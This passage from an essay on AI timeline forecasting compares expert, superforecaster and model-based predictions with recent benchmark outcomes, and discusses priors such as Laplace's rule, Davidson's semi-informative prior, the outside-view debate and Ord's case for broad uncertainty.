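Newer panels have had similar trouble. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started monthly surveys to track what experts and the public believe about AI (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). For some questions, panellists predict what the panel will later conclude. The institute first reported that experts gave a 23% chance to a scenario of rapid progress by 2030. It corrected this after the blogger titotal objected in a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would choose that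 scenario as the closest match. An expert who was sure progress would be moderate could have given the same answer if she expected about a quarter of her colleagues to choose the rapid scenario.

### The tournament's first scores

By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. Four of those 38 concerned AI benchmarks or competitions, and AI did better on all four than either group expected. The next table shows the probabilities each group had given to the actual outcomes, as reported by the Forecasting Research Institute.

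| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results are far from independent, because language models improved faster than expected and this raised every score. Treated as a single result, they were about three times as probable under the specialists' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. If they were independent, the ratio would be about 65.

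Specialists did worse than superforecasters on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters expected $4.50. The actual figure was $7.50. For carbon dioxide captured from the air, specialists forecast 0.60 million tonnes a year and superforecasters 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Specialists expected faster progress than superforecasters did in both AI and green technology, which proved right only for AI. Their AI scores may therefore partly reflect a general optimism about technology.

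Across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Individual forecasters from both groups were less accurate than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the choice of questions, since many were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Expecting little change is sensible for such questions, and superforecasters earned their reputation on similar ones. But AI benchmarks belong to a different class, in which expecting no change would have been a serious mistake.

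### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

People who follow AI closely did better on short-range questions. Epoch AI checked forecasts for the end of 2025 that 421 people had made in a survey by the website AI Digest. Half of the respondents expected machines to be better and cheaper than people at every task by 2030.

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (1 = human expert) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
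| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench, hacking tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, ordinary computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

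Their success on FrontierMath is less striking than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 model raised the best score from 2% to 24% around the time the survey opened. Their revenue forecasts were too low partly because the survey gave a figure from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold in a year.

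The most recent review, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), covers the 18 months to October 2026. Todd concluded that superforecasters and the general public had been furthest off, that AI experts had done better but still expected progress to be too slow, and that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it was $100 billion by July. Todd himself had forecast a FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026, higher than most of his fellow panellists did, but the best score reached 94% in September.

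The largest error was about mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, the median date for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, about 28 years early. Even Todd, who was optimistic about AI, had given this less than a one in ten chance of happening by the end of 2027.

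Todd had argued in 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, which gives him some reason to emphasise results that came early. But he reports his own errors, and the misses he lists are too large for selective reporting to explain. He also notes that most people correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

Todd's verdict on company leaders seems too kind if it extends to their most famous claims. He thinks readers would have done well to assume that anything the leaders promised within six months would take six to 18 months. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the anonymous website AI Forecast Ledger, had resolved five prominent predictions by August, and only the one about Olympiad gold came true. Among the failures was Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Five predictions chosen for their prominence are a poor sample,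 and some were wrong only about the date. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrongly predicted that AI would write 90% of code in 2025, but by late 2026 it was writing most of the code at leading laboratories.

### Superforecasters have changed their minds

Superforecasters and specialists used to disagree about the date of AGI, but that gap has largely disappeared. In the institute's spring 2026 survey, the superforecasters' median was 2047, three years earlier than the specialists'. The superforecasters also expected AI to succeed on 80% of eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while the specialists expected this by 2030.

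The Forecasting Research Institute asked the same 264 experts and superforecasters in mid-2025 and again in spring 2026 to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. A 7 is a technology of the decade, such as the credit card, and an 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The superforecasters had been more surprised, and they rightly changed their ratings more. Their average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, about twice the experts' rise from 7.86 to 8.06.

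Both groups may still be a little too cautious. They expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, but on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model with a horizon of three hours and six minutes.

Superforecasters and AI specialists still disagree about how suddenly AI might accelerate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026 (2026)* describes a pilot study in which both groups estimated the chance that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. The median estimate was 20% among AI forecasting experts and 8% among superforecasters. That would be three times the earlier pace, compared with the doubling that METR estimated for Anthropic in October.

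The widest disagreement is now among specialists. Members of the AI Futures Project keep moving their forecasts earlier. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that, impressed by a new model, he had lowered the time horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. By November the group expected superhuman AI researchers in 2027. Forecasts from the experts on the institute's panel, who include economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, still differ from that forecast by more than twenty years. The category of "specialist" is now too broad to help a forecaster decide whom to trust.

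### Seventy years of failed predictions

Sceptics often answer such forecasts by pointing to earlier ones that failed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Two years later Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected the problem of creating AI to be substantially solved within a generation. If the reference class is predictions like these, the base rate of success is zero.

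Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected past AI predictions in 2012 and found that forecasters tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. Experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts, and like those of predictions that had already failed. Luke Muehlhauser, then at Open Philanthropy, reviewed the history in 2016 and thought that the hype had peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers had exaggerated how widespread it was. If he is right, the reference class of past AI predictions consists mostly of statements by a small number of people in one period.

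A success rate of zero was also inevitable, however good the forecasters were. As long as there is no AGI, the only predictions of its arrival that can be settled are those whose deadlines have passed, such as AGI by 1985, and all of them were too early. A prediction that AGI will not come before 2050 can't fail until AGI arrives. Once an event occurs, predictions can also turn out to have been too late, as all the failed predictions about mathematics did.

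The failed predictions also add little to the evidence that other methods already use. Simon was wrong because AGI had not arrived by 1985, and Laplace's rule and Davidson's calculation both already include the years leading up to 1985 among their 70 failures. A forecaster who starts from either prior and then lowers the probability of AGI further because past predictions failed is counting the same years twice.

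How much weight the failures deserve depends on what counts as a trial. The period since 1956 contains only two complete 25-year windows, ending in 1981 and 2006, so Laplace's rule gives a 25% chance of AGI in the next such window. If fifty people each predicted AGI within 25 years and we count each prediction as a separate failure, the rule gives 2%. But most of those people relied on the same methods and shared the same enthusiasm, so the second calculation counts one mistake many times.

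The record does justify giving less weight to a specialist's feeling that AGI is near. If researchers name a date about twenty years ahead whatever the state of the technology, that date is not evidence of when AGI will arrive. This is a bigger problem for the moderate forecasts than for the extreme ones. The panel's medians of 2047 and 2050 are 21 and 24 years away, which fits that habit. A forecast of 2027 can't come from the habit, though it could come from the kind of excitement that misled Simon.

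The record of failed AGI predictions is less relevant to forecasts based on measurements. Simon had no long series of results showing how machine abilities grew with computing power. Today's forecasters have such data, and in the past few years those who extended the trends have more often underestimated progress than overestimated it. Predictions about AI therefore fall into at least two reference classes: predictions of AGI, which have always given dates that were too early, and recent predictions about measurable abilities, which have mostly given dates that were too late.

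### Whether short-range accuracy supports a long-range prior

There is little evidence so far that people who forecast benchmarks well are more reliable about AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute compared each participant's accuracy on the settled questions with their estimates of long-term risks, and found correlations close to zero. In the survey Epoch AI checked, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as people who expected them later.

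Short-term and long-term questions about AI test different beliefs. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil could agree on next year's benchmark scores and still differ by decades about AGI, because Erdil thinks the scores are weaker evidence of how close AGI is. Forecasters do well on short-term questions mostly by extending trends sensibly. Those questions don't test their beliefs about what happens after the trend has run another ten years, or about whether high benchmark scores translate into useful work. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022), before the tournament, that forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to long-term questions because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find.

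The AI results still justify some shift towards the specialists, but only a limited one. Someone in 2022 who gave equal weight to the superforecasters' 1% and the specialists' 9% for AGI by 2030 would have estimated 5%. Favouring the specialists by a factor of three raises this to about 7%, and favouring them by a factor of 65 raises it to just under 9%. Weighting the groups by their scores can't produce an estimate outside the range of their forecasts. If both groups were too cautious about AGI, as they were about all four AI results, the right estimate may be above 9%.

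The next large set of tournament questions will be settled in 2030, including the one about Bostrom and AGI. A negative answer would barely favour the superforecasters, who gave it a 99% chance, over the specialists, who gave it 91%. A positive answer would favour the specialists by nine to one. Until then, several more years without AGI can make someone who shares the superforecasters' prior feel confirmed, but would give the specialists almost no reason to change their minds.

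## The forecasts side by side: which choices matter most and which can be defended

The forecasts covered so far predict different events. The table gives the probability that each event happens by the end of 2036, where the forecasters stated one or their method yields one. The probabilities take account of the record up to 2026, except those from the biological anchors, Roodman's equation and the 2023 survey, which keep their original dates.

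| Forecast | Event | Compared with | Unit of effort or time | Most sensitive input | Probability by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | AGI | Only the failures so far | Years | Start date | 12% from 1956, 40% from 2012 |
| Semi-informative prior | AGI | Ambitious goals of scientific fields | Years | First-trial probability | 2.6% (0.9% to 5.6%) |
| Semi-informative prior | AGI | Ambitious goals of scientific fields | 1% rises in total researcher-years | First-trial probability | 5.0% |
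| Semi-informative prior | AGI | Ambitious goals of scientific fields | 1% rises in the largest training run | Future growth in compute | 7.4% |
| Biological anchors (2020) | AI that could raise world growth to 30% | Brains and evolution | FLOP | Progress in algorithms | 18% (2% to 45%) |
| Roodman's equation | World growth above 30% | World output since 10,000 BCE | Size of the economy | Which years of data to use | Over 10% |
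| Count of accelerations | A change like farming or industry | Two past accelerations | Doublings of output | Counting doublings or years | 6%, or 0.2% in years |
| General-purpose technologies | Start of an AI productivity boom | Electrification | Years of adoption | How to measure adoption | None (dates from 2036 to 2058) |
| Task-length trend | AI completes half of year-long software tasks | Its own past growth | Doublings of task length | Doubling time | None (dates from 2028 to 2030) |
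| AI Futures Project | AI that could automate all white-collar work | Recent speed-up of AI research | Research progress | How the speed-up continues | At least 35% to 65% |
| Expert panel (2026) | AGI, as judged by the panel | Each expert's choice | None | Each expert's judgement | Under 20% |
| AI researchers (2023) | Machines better than people at every task | Each researcher's choice | None | Wording of the question | 10% to 50% |
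| AI researchers (2023) | Full automation of labour | Each researcher's choice | None | Wording of the question | Just under 10% |

The 6% row applies the past rate of two accelerations in 15.5 doublings to ten years of 3% growth. The panel's row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, in which the median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 25% chance of arriving by 2039. Multiplying the two gives 20% by 2039, so the chance by 2036 must be lower.

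Methods that count only past failures or past accelerations give low probabilities, while forecasts that use what AI can do now are mostly higher. Epoch AI found a similar split in its 2023 comparison of forecasts for 2050. Davidson's prior gave 11% and the biological anchors gave 47%. A model that counted the insights AI still needs gave 8%, as did one based on Hanson's growth modes. Judgement-based forecasts ranged from 40% to 63%.

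Epoch AI's staff also weighted the models by how much they trusted each one, giving 50% to the biological anchors and 28% to Davidson's prior. The weighted average was 27% by 2050. They warned that the method of averaging mattered even more than the weights. For example, the ordinary average of a 2.6% forecast and a 50% forecast is 26%, but taking the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 14%.

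### Separating the event from the prior

Some of these forecasts are compatible even though they seem to conflict. For example, Davidson's separate report on economic growth put the chance that advanced AI would cause explosive growth at more than a third. Someone who uses one third and gives AGI a 30% chance should therefore give explosive growth a 10% chance.

In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the choice of event moved the median by 69 years. But *Even after GPT-4, AI researchers forecasted a 50% chance of…* reports that the dates by which respondents gave a 10% chance were only ten years apart, 2027 and 2037. The choice of event therefore matters less to someone who mainly wants to know whether AI could arrive soon than to someone who wants a median date.

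Forecasters disagree even about the timing of the same event. In 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil all forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median was 2027. Erdil's was much later, and even after moving his forecast earlier, he expected full automation of remote work only in 2045.

Which organisation published a forecast doesn't explain the differences either, since Open Philanthropy published both the biological anchors forecast, with a median in the early 2050s, and Davidson's prior, with a median after 2100. A commenter in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* said the organisation's overall median around 2020 was about 30 years away. That is close to the biological anchors median, so Open Philanthropy seems to have given that forecast much more weight than the prior.

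The table's AGI forecasts based only on counting failures all concern the same event, yet their probabilities range from 0.9% to 40%. They differ by a factor of more than 40, which is more than the survey's two events differ for the same year. The record of failures can narrow this spread, however.

### Reweighting priors by how well they predicted the failures

A forecaster who can't choose between two priors can use both and give each a weight. She then updates the weights with Bayes' theorem, multiplying each one by the probability of what happened under that prior and rescaling them so that they add up to one.

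Suppose she started in 1956 with equal weights on Laplace's rule and on a prior with a first-trial probability of 1/300. The chance of 70 years without AGI was 1/71, or 1.4%, under Laplace's rule and 299/369, or 81%, under the other prior. Her weights should now be about 2% and 98%, so Laplace's rule hardly affects her forecast.

| Priors with equal starting weights | Chance each gave the record | Weights now | 2027–2036 with the old weights | With the new weights |
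|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace from 1956; 1/300 from 1956 | 1.4%; 81% | 2%; 98% | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| Laplace from 2012; 1/300 from 1956 | 6.7%; 81% | 8%; 92% | 21% | 5.5% |
| 1/100 from 1956; 1/1,000 from 1956 | 59%; 93% | 39%; 61% | 3.3% | 2.7% |
| 1/50 from 2012; 1/300 from 1956 | 78%; 81% | 49%; 51% | 8.2% | 8.1% |

Reweighting is necessary, as Davidson shows with an imaginary button. Alex thinks there is a 50% chance that the button makes a sound half the time and a 50% chance that it never makes one. If he never changes those weights, he gives every press a 25% chance of a sound, which adds up to a 58% chance of at least one sound in three presses. That contradicts his belief that there is a 50% chance the button will stay silent forever. If he instead shifts weight towards the silent button after each quiet press, the chance for three presses is 44%, which is consistent with that belief.

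In Davidson's report, reweighting mostly lowered high forecasts and barely changed low ones. Equal initial weights on first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000 shifted to 7%, 36% and 56% by 2020, which lowered the chance of AGI by 2036 from 9.5% to 5.4%. With first-trial probabilities of 1/1,000 and 1/10,000, the forecast barely moved. When Davidson mixed his central calendar-year prior with an optimistic one based on training compute, reweighting lowered the forecast from 13% to 8.3%. Almost no combination that started above 5% ended below it.

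He treated the idea that AGI is impossible as one more hypothesis that predicts failure every year, so a higher first-trial probability can lower the forecast. Suppose someone starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible. As her first-trial probability rises from 1/1,000 to 1/50, her forecast for 2036 rises from 1.2% to 7.9%, but at 1/10 it drops to 5.9%. At 1/10, she was so confident of an early success that after 64 failures she concludes AGI probably can't be built.

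With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the 70 failures up to 2026 raise a 10% chance of impossibility only to 12%. This calculation also leaves out good evidence against impossibility. Davidson notes that humans show general intelligence can exist, and AI progress since he wrote makes it harder to believe that machines can never have it.

The last row of the table matters most for today's forecasts. A first-trial probability of 1/50 counted from 2012 gives AGI a 14% chance in the next ten years, and the failures so far barely help us choose between this prior and the central one. The 14 failures since 2012 are too few to count against 1/50, and the 56 earlier failures are excluded on the assumption that AGI was out of reach before 2012.

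Nobody in 1956 could have known that neural networks would take off in 2012. A forecaster picks 2012 because she knows what happened to AI afterwards, so her 14% already includes some evidence about the technology. She can legitimately do this, but she can't then count the success of deep learning again when she updates on AI's abilities.

### How much the prior matters once evidence comes in

We can't tell from the failures whether the probability of AGI by 2036 should be 3% or 14%. To go further, a forecaster has to judge how much more likely we would be to see today's AI systems if AGI were coming by 2036 than if it weren't. The next table applies Bayes' theorem to four priors and three possible answers to that question.

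| Prior for 2027–2036 | Equally likely either way | 10 times as likely | 100 times as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% (1/1,000 from 1956) | 0.9% | 9% | 48% |
| 2.6% (1/300 from 1956) | 2.6% | 21% | 73% |
| 8% (1/300 from 1956 mixed with 1/50 from 2012) | 8% | 47% | 90% |
| 14% (1/50 from 2012) | 14% | 61% | 94% |

How forecasters judge the evidence affects the result at least as much as the prior does. Suppose two people both start at 2.6%. If one thinks today's systems are 9 times as likely in a world where AGI is near as in one where it isn't, that person will reach 20%. If the other thinks they are 69 times as likely, that person will reach 65%. Those results are roughly the panel's figure and the top of the AI Futures Project's range. So a large gap between two final forecasts doesn't prove that the forecasters started from different priors. Asking them for their priors, the number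 in the first column, would be a good way to find out.

The first-trial probability is more worth arguing about than the start date or the virtual successes. Raising it from 1/1,000 to 1/100 multiplies the prior by six, while the other two choices hardly change the prior once the first-trial probability is around 1/300.

### The dispute over the "outside view"

Nobody has found a neutral way to choose the class that sets the first-trial probability. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, a 2005 mailing-list exchange, one writer proposed a class for events that seem to have no precedent. He would collect past predictions of such events and see how often they came true. Another objected that if the class isn't obvious, "you can't make one up and call that an 'outside view'".

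Yudkowsky developed the objection in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. A blogger had dismissed the idea of self-improving AI by grouping it with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had supposedly never come true. Robin Hanson had instead grouped it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and predicted an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky could have added a third class, containing the origin of life and the origin of human design, and concluded from it that people who expect continuity end up looking far too conservative. He wrote that whatever happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that it resembled the right class all along.

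The research that made the outside view respectable studied everyday tasks. In one experiment, people who made detailed plans for their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week early, and people who just guessed expected to finish four days early. Both groups finished three days early on average. Similarly, students who hand in every essay a day before the deadline will probably do so again, whatever they say about the next one. Yudkowsky compared this to drawing another ball from the same barrel, because the new case resembles the past ones as closely as they resemble each other. He doubted that farming and self-improving AI were that similar.

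Hanson replied in the comments that he had spent a lot of time on the details of Yudkowsky's arguments, so it was unfair to accuse him of using one projection to end the discussion. He saw the inside and outside views as two ends of a scale. He cared most about whether a forecaster's concepts were well grounded, and suggested checking how well people had done with concepts like "intelligence" and "self-improving" in the past. Yudkowsky wanted to strip away the labels, list the bare events and ask how much we can learn about AI from them. He thought people often search for a reference class that supports what they already believe.

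Yudkowsky's barrel is a good test, and most of the comparisons in this debate fail it. But the causal reasoning he offers instead produces, in his words, "weak, vague predictions". He was willing to predict that some AI would eventually improve itself very quickly, but that doesn't help anyone who needs a probability for 2036. A forecaster who wants a number has to base it on something, and a poor comparison stated openly is easier to criticise than an intuition.

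Kokotajlo's *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) proposed that people stop using the term "outside view". He had heard it applied to reference classes, extended trends, averages of several methods, deference to experts and the feeling that an idea sounds too much like science fiction. He had also heard people describe Cotra's biological anchors as both an outside view and an inside view. He estimated that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class, yet the other uses benefited from the good reputation of reference classes. He recommended naming the actual method each time. For example, someone who has raised an estimate because people are usually too optimistic should call that a correction for bias and explain how she chose its size.

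A later reviewer agreed that people should be more specific but found a permanent ban too strong. He argued that people also misuse words like "truth" and "capitalism", yet the concepts remain useful. Another reader kept both terms because he saw a real difference between reasoning from patterns and reasoning from mechanisms. Kokotajlo stood by his proposal and said that whether it helped would depend on how it worked in practice.

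His vocabulary clarifies part of the comparison table. He uses "reference class" only for many closely similar cases and calls anything looser an analogy. By that standard, brains, electrification and the two accelerations are analogies. Among the classes Davidson used, mathematical conjectures have the best data, but he considers them the least relevant to AGI.

### Four tests for a forecast

People who disagree about the right reference class could still accept some of the same checks, and some forecasts fail them. A sound forecast should give nearly the same answer when only the units change. Its reasoning should also give sensible results for other technologies, fit what has happened since, and take account of the available evidence.

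**Units.** Laplace's rule passes the test now, though it would have failed in 1956, and Davidson's prior passes at any date. Switching from years to training compute raises his forecast from 2.6% to 7.4%, but that switch depends on a claim about what drives AI progress, which people can dispute.

The forecast from counting past accelerations depends heavily on the choice of unit, since it gives 6% in doublings and 0.2% in years. Someone can still use it if they can defend doublings, as Davidson does for technological progress generally. The biological anchors also depend on a choice of unit, though less obviously, because they treat each order of magnitude of FLOP alike. Spreading the probability evenly over FLOP instead, from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹, would put 90% of it above 10⁴⁰, within a factor of ten of the evolution anchor. The task-length trend depends on how researchers define the horizon. Survey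 answers change substantially with the wording of the question, which is the equivalent of a change of units.

Laplace's rule fails for other technologies, because it gives a newly finished building an even chance of collapsing within a year. After his investigation, Davidson had less trust in priors whose main appeal was simplicity or symmetry.

He also asked whether his method would make the coming of the Messiah or the discovery of the philosopher's stone too likely. He thinks not, because no serious scientific field is pursuing them, people have been looking for centuries, and they may well be impossible, all of which lower the probability his method gives. A colony on Mars needs different treatment, since there would be clear signs years in advance.

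These answers are reasonable, but a method with so many adjustable inputs can avoid almost any absurd result. Chess is a harder case because the outcome is known. A first-trial probability of 1/300 in 1956 would have given a 12% chance of a machine beating the world champion by 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue did it. Davidson would presumably have used a higher value for chess, and he accepts that his judgements may not be sensitive enough to small changes in the goal. Nobody has yet tested the method, as he proposed, on technologies that people in 1920 expected to matter.

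Other methods have mixed records outside AI forecasting. An equation closely related to the growth equation implied that population would become infinite last month. Electrification was a poor guide to the computer boom. The steady trend in transistors lasted, while the one in clock speeds ended. The specialists who did better than superforecasters on AI questions did worse on hydrogen.

The years without AGI are strong evidence against Laplace's prior but barely test Davidson's. The biological anchors forecast was more testable, and it did badly. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra's report gave less than a 10% chance of AGI as early as forecasters now typically expect. The corrected version gives a date near 2030, but the correction was made after seeing the data, so it has yet to pass a test on new data.

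World economic growth has stayed far below what Roodman's equation projects. The slow spread of AI through businesses fits the history of electricity quite well. Task length has grown exponentially, as the original trend projected, but faster than that trend and more slowly than the curve in *AI 2027*. These results cover one or two years, and they support extending a trend for about that long.

Davidson deliberately left out evidence about AI's abilities, which suits a prior but not a final forecast. Trends in task length use the most direct evidence available, but nobody knows what length corresponds to AGI. The biological anchors do set a threshold for AGI, but it is their weakest part. Kokotajlo praised Cotra's model but replaced the anchors with his own estimate of the compute AGI needs, according to *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*. Expert panels can consider all the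 evidence, but nobody can check how they weighed it. 80,000 Hours looked at five groups of forecasters and found none of them especially reliable.

No forecast passes all four tests. Davidson's range of 1/1,000 to 1/100 is defensible as a starting point, and so is a higher value with a 2012 start date if the forecaster doesn't count the rise of deep learning twice. Laplace's rule isn't defensible from either start date. Its result is so far above Davidson's only because it assumes absurd initial optimism. Measured trends are defensible for the next year or two. Forecasters who extend them further need to explain what will keep them going and what level would count as transformative AI.

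### Ord's case for a broad distribution

In 2026, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued from this disagreement that most people should spread their probability across both short and long timelines rather than commit to either. His own forecast is for AI that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. His median is 2038, with a 10% chance that it arrives within three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than a century.

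Ord's main reason is that well-informed people from different fields disagree, and anyone with a narrow range has to believe that almost all the others see things less clearly. He adds that forecasters are less certain than their reputations suggest. Kokotajlo was known for short timelines, but in the distribution Ord cites, he gave only a 27% chance that AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive by the end of 2028, his single most likely year. His median was 2030, and he gave a 10% chance to dates after 2050, a spread that would be hidden if his forecast were reported as "four years".

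Ord doesn't think uncertainty allows people to pick whichever date suits them. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't plan as if it won't. But Ord thinks long projects can still be worthwhile. By his estimate, a book that takes five years to have an effect has a one in five chance of coming too late, so it keeps about 80% of its expected value.

One reader accepted the broad distribution but not the advice. He put the chance of fully automated AI research at 25% within two and a half years and 50% within five, but thought most people should still concentrate on early dates. He argued that fewer people are prepared for early dates, that the risks are greater, and that work aimed at them usually remains useful if AI takes longer. This disagreement is about where effort does the most good, and two people with identical probabilities could have it.

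Ord was forecasting a civilisational change, and his examples included AI able to take over, half of all people becoming permanently unemployable, and a doubling of the rate of technological progress. Other readers objected that these could come years apart. Ord agreed that his threshold was vague, but said a precise one would be less useful. Forecasting when AI will replace 99% of remote jobs, for instance, requires working out how hard the last few jobs are to automate, which hardly matters for deciding when AI must be safe. Another reader thought the gaps would be short anyway, because AI that had made half of humanity unemployable would also be doing AI research extremely fast.

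The objection affects the argument from disagreement because some of the spread among experts comes from their forecasting different events. Someone who averages their dates will treat that part of the spread as uncertainty about a single event. Ord's case is strongest when the experts forecast the same event, as in the three forecasts of remote work from 2023. Even then, the experts needn't keep equal weights forever. The accuracy of their forecasts for the next few years will give some reason to trust one expert more than another, just as 70 failures gave some reason to choose between Laplace's rule and its rivals.

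A distribution's breadth also doesn't determine where it is centred. Ord's estimates, one in five within five years and an even chance by 2038, imply a probability between 20% and 50% by 2036. Davidson's central prior is far broader, with a median in 2395, and gives 2.6% by 2036. Both forecasts reflect deep uncertainty, so the difference must come from how much Ord thinks we have already learned from AI's progress.
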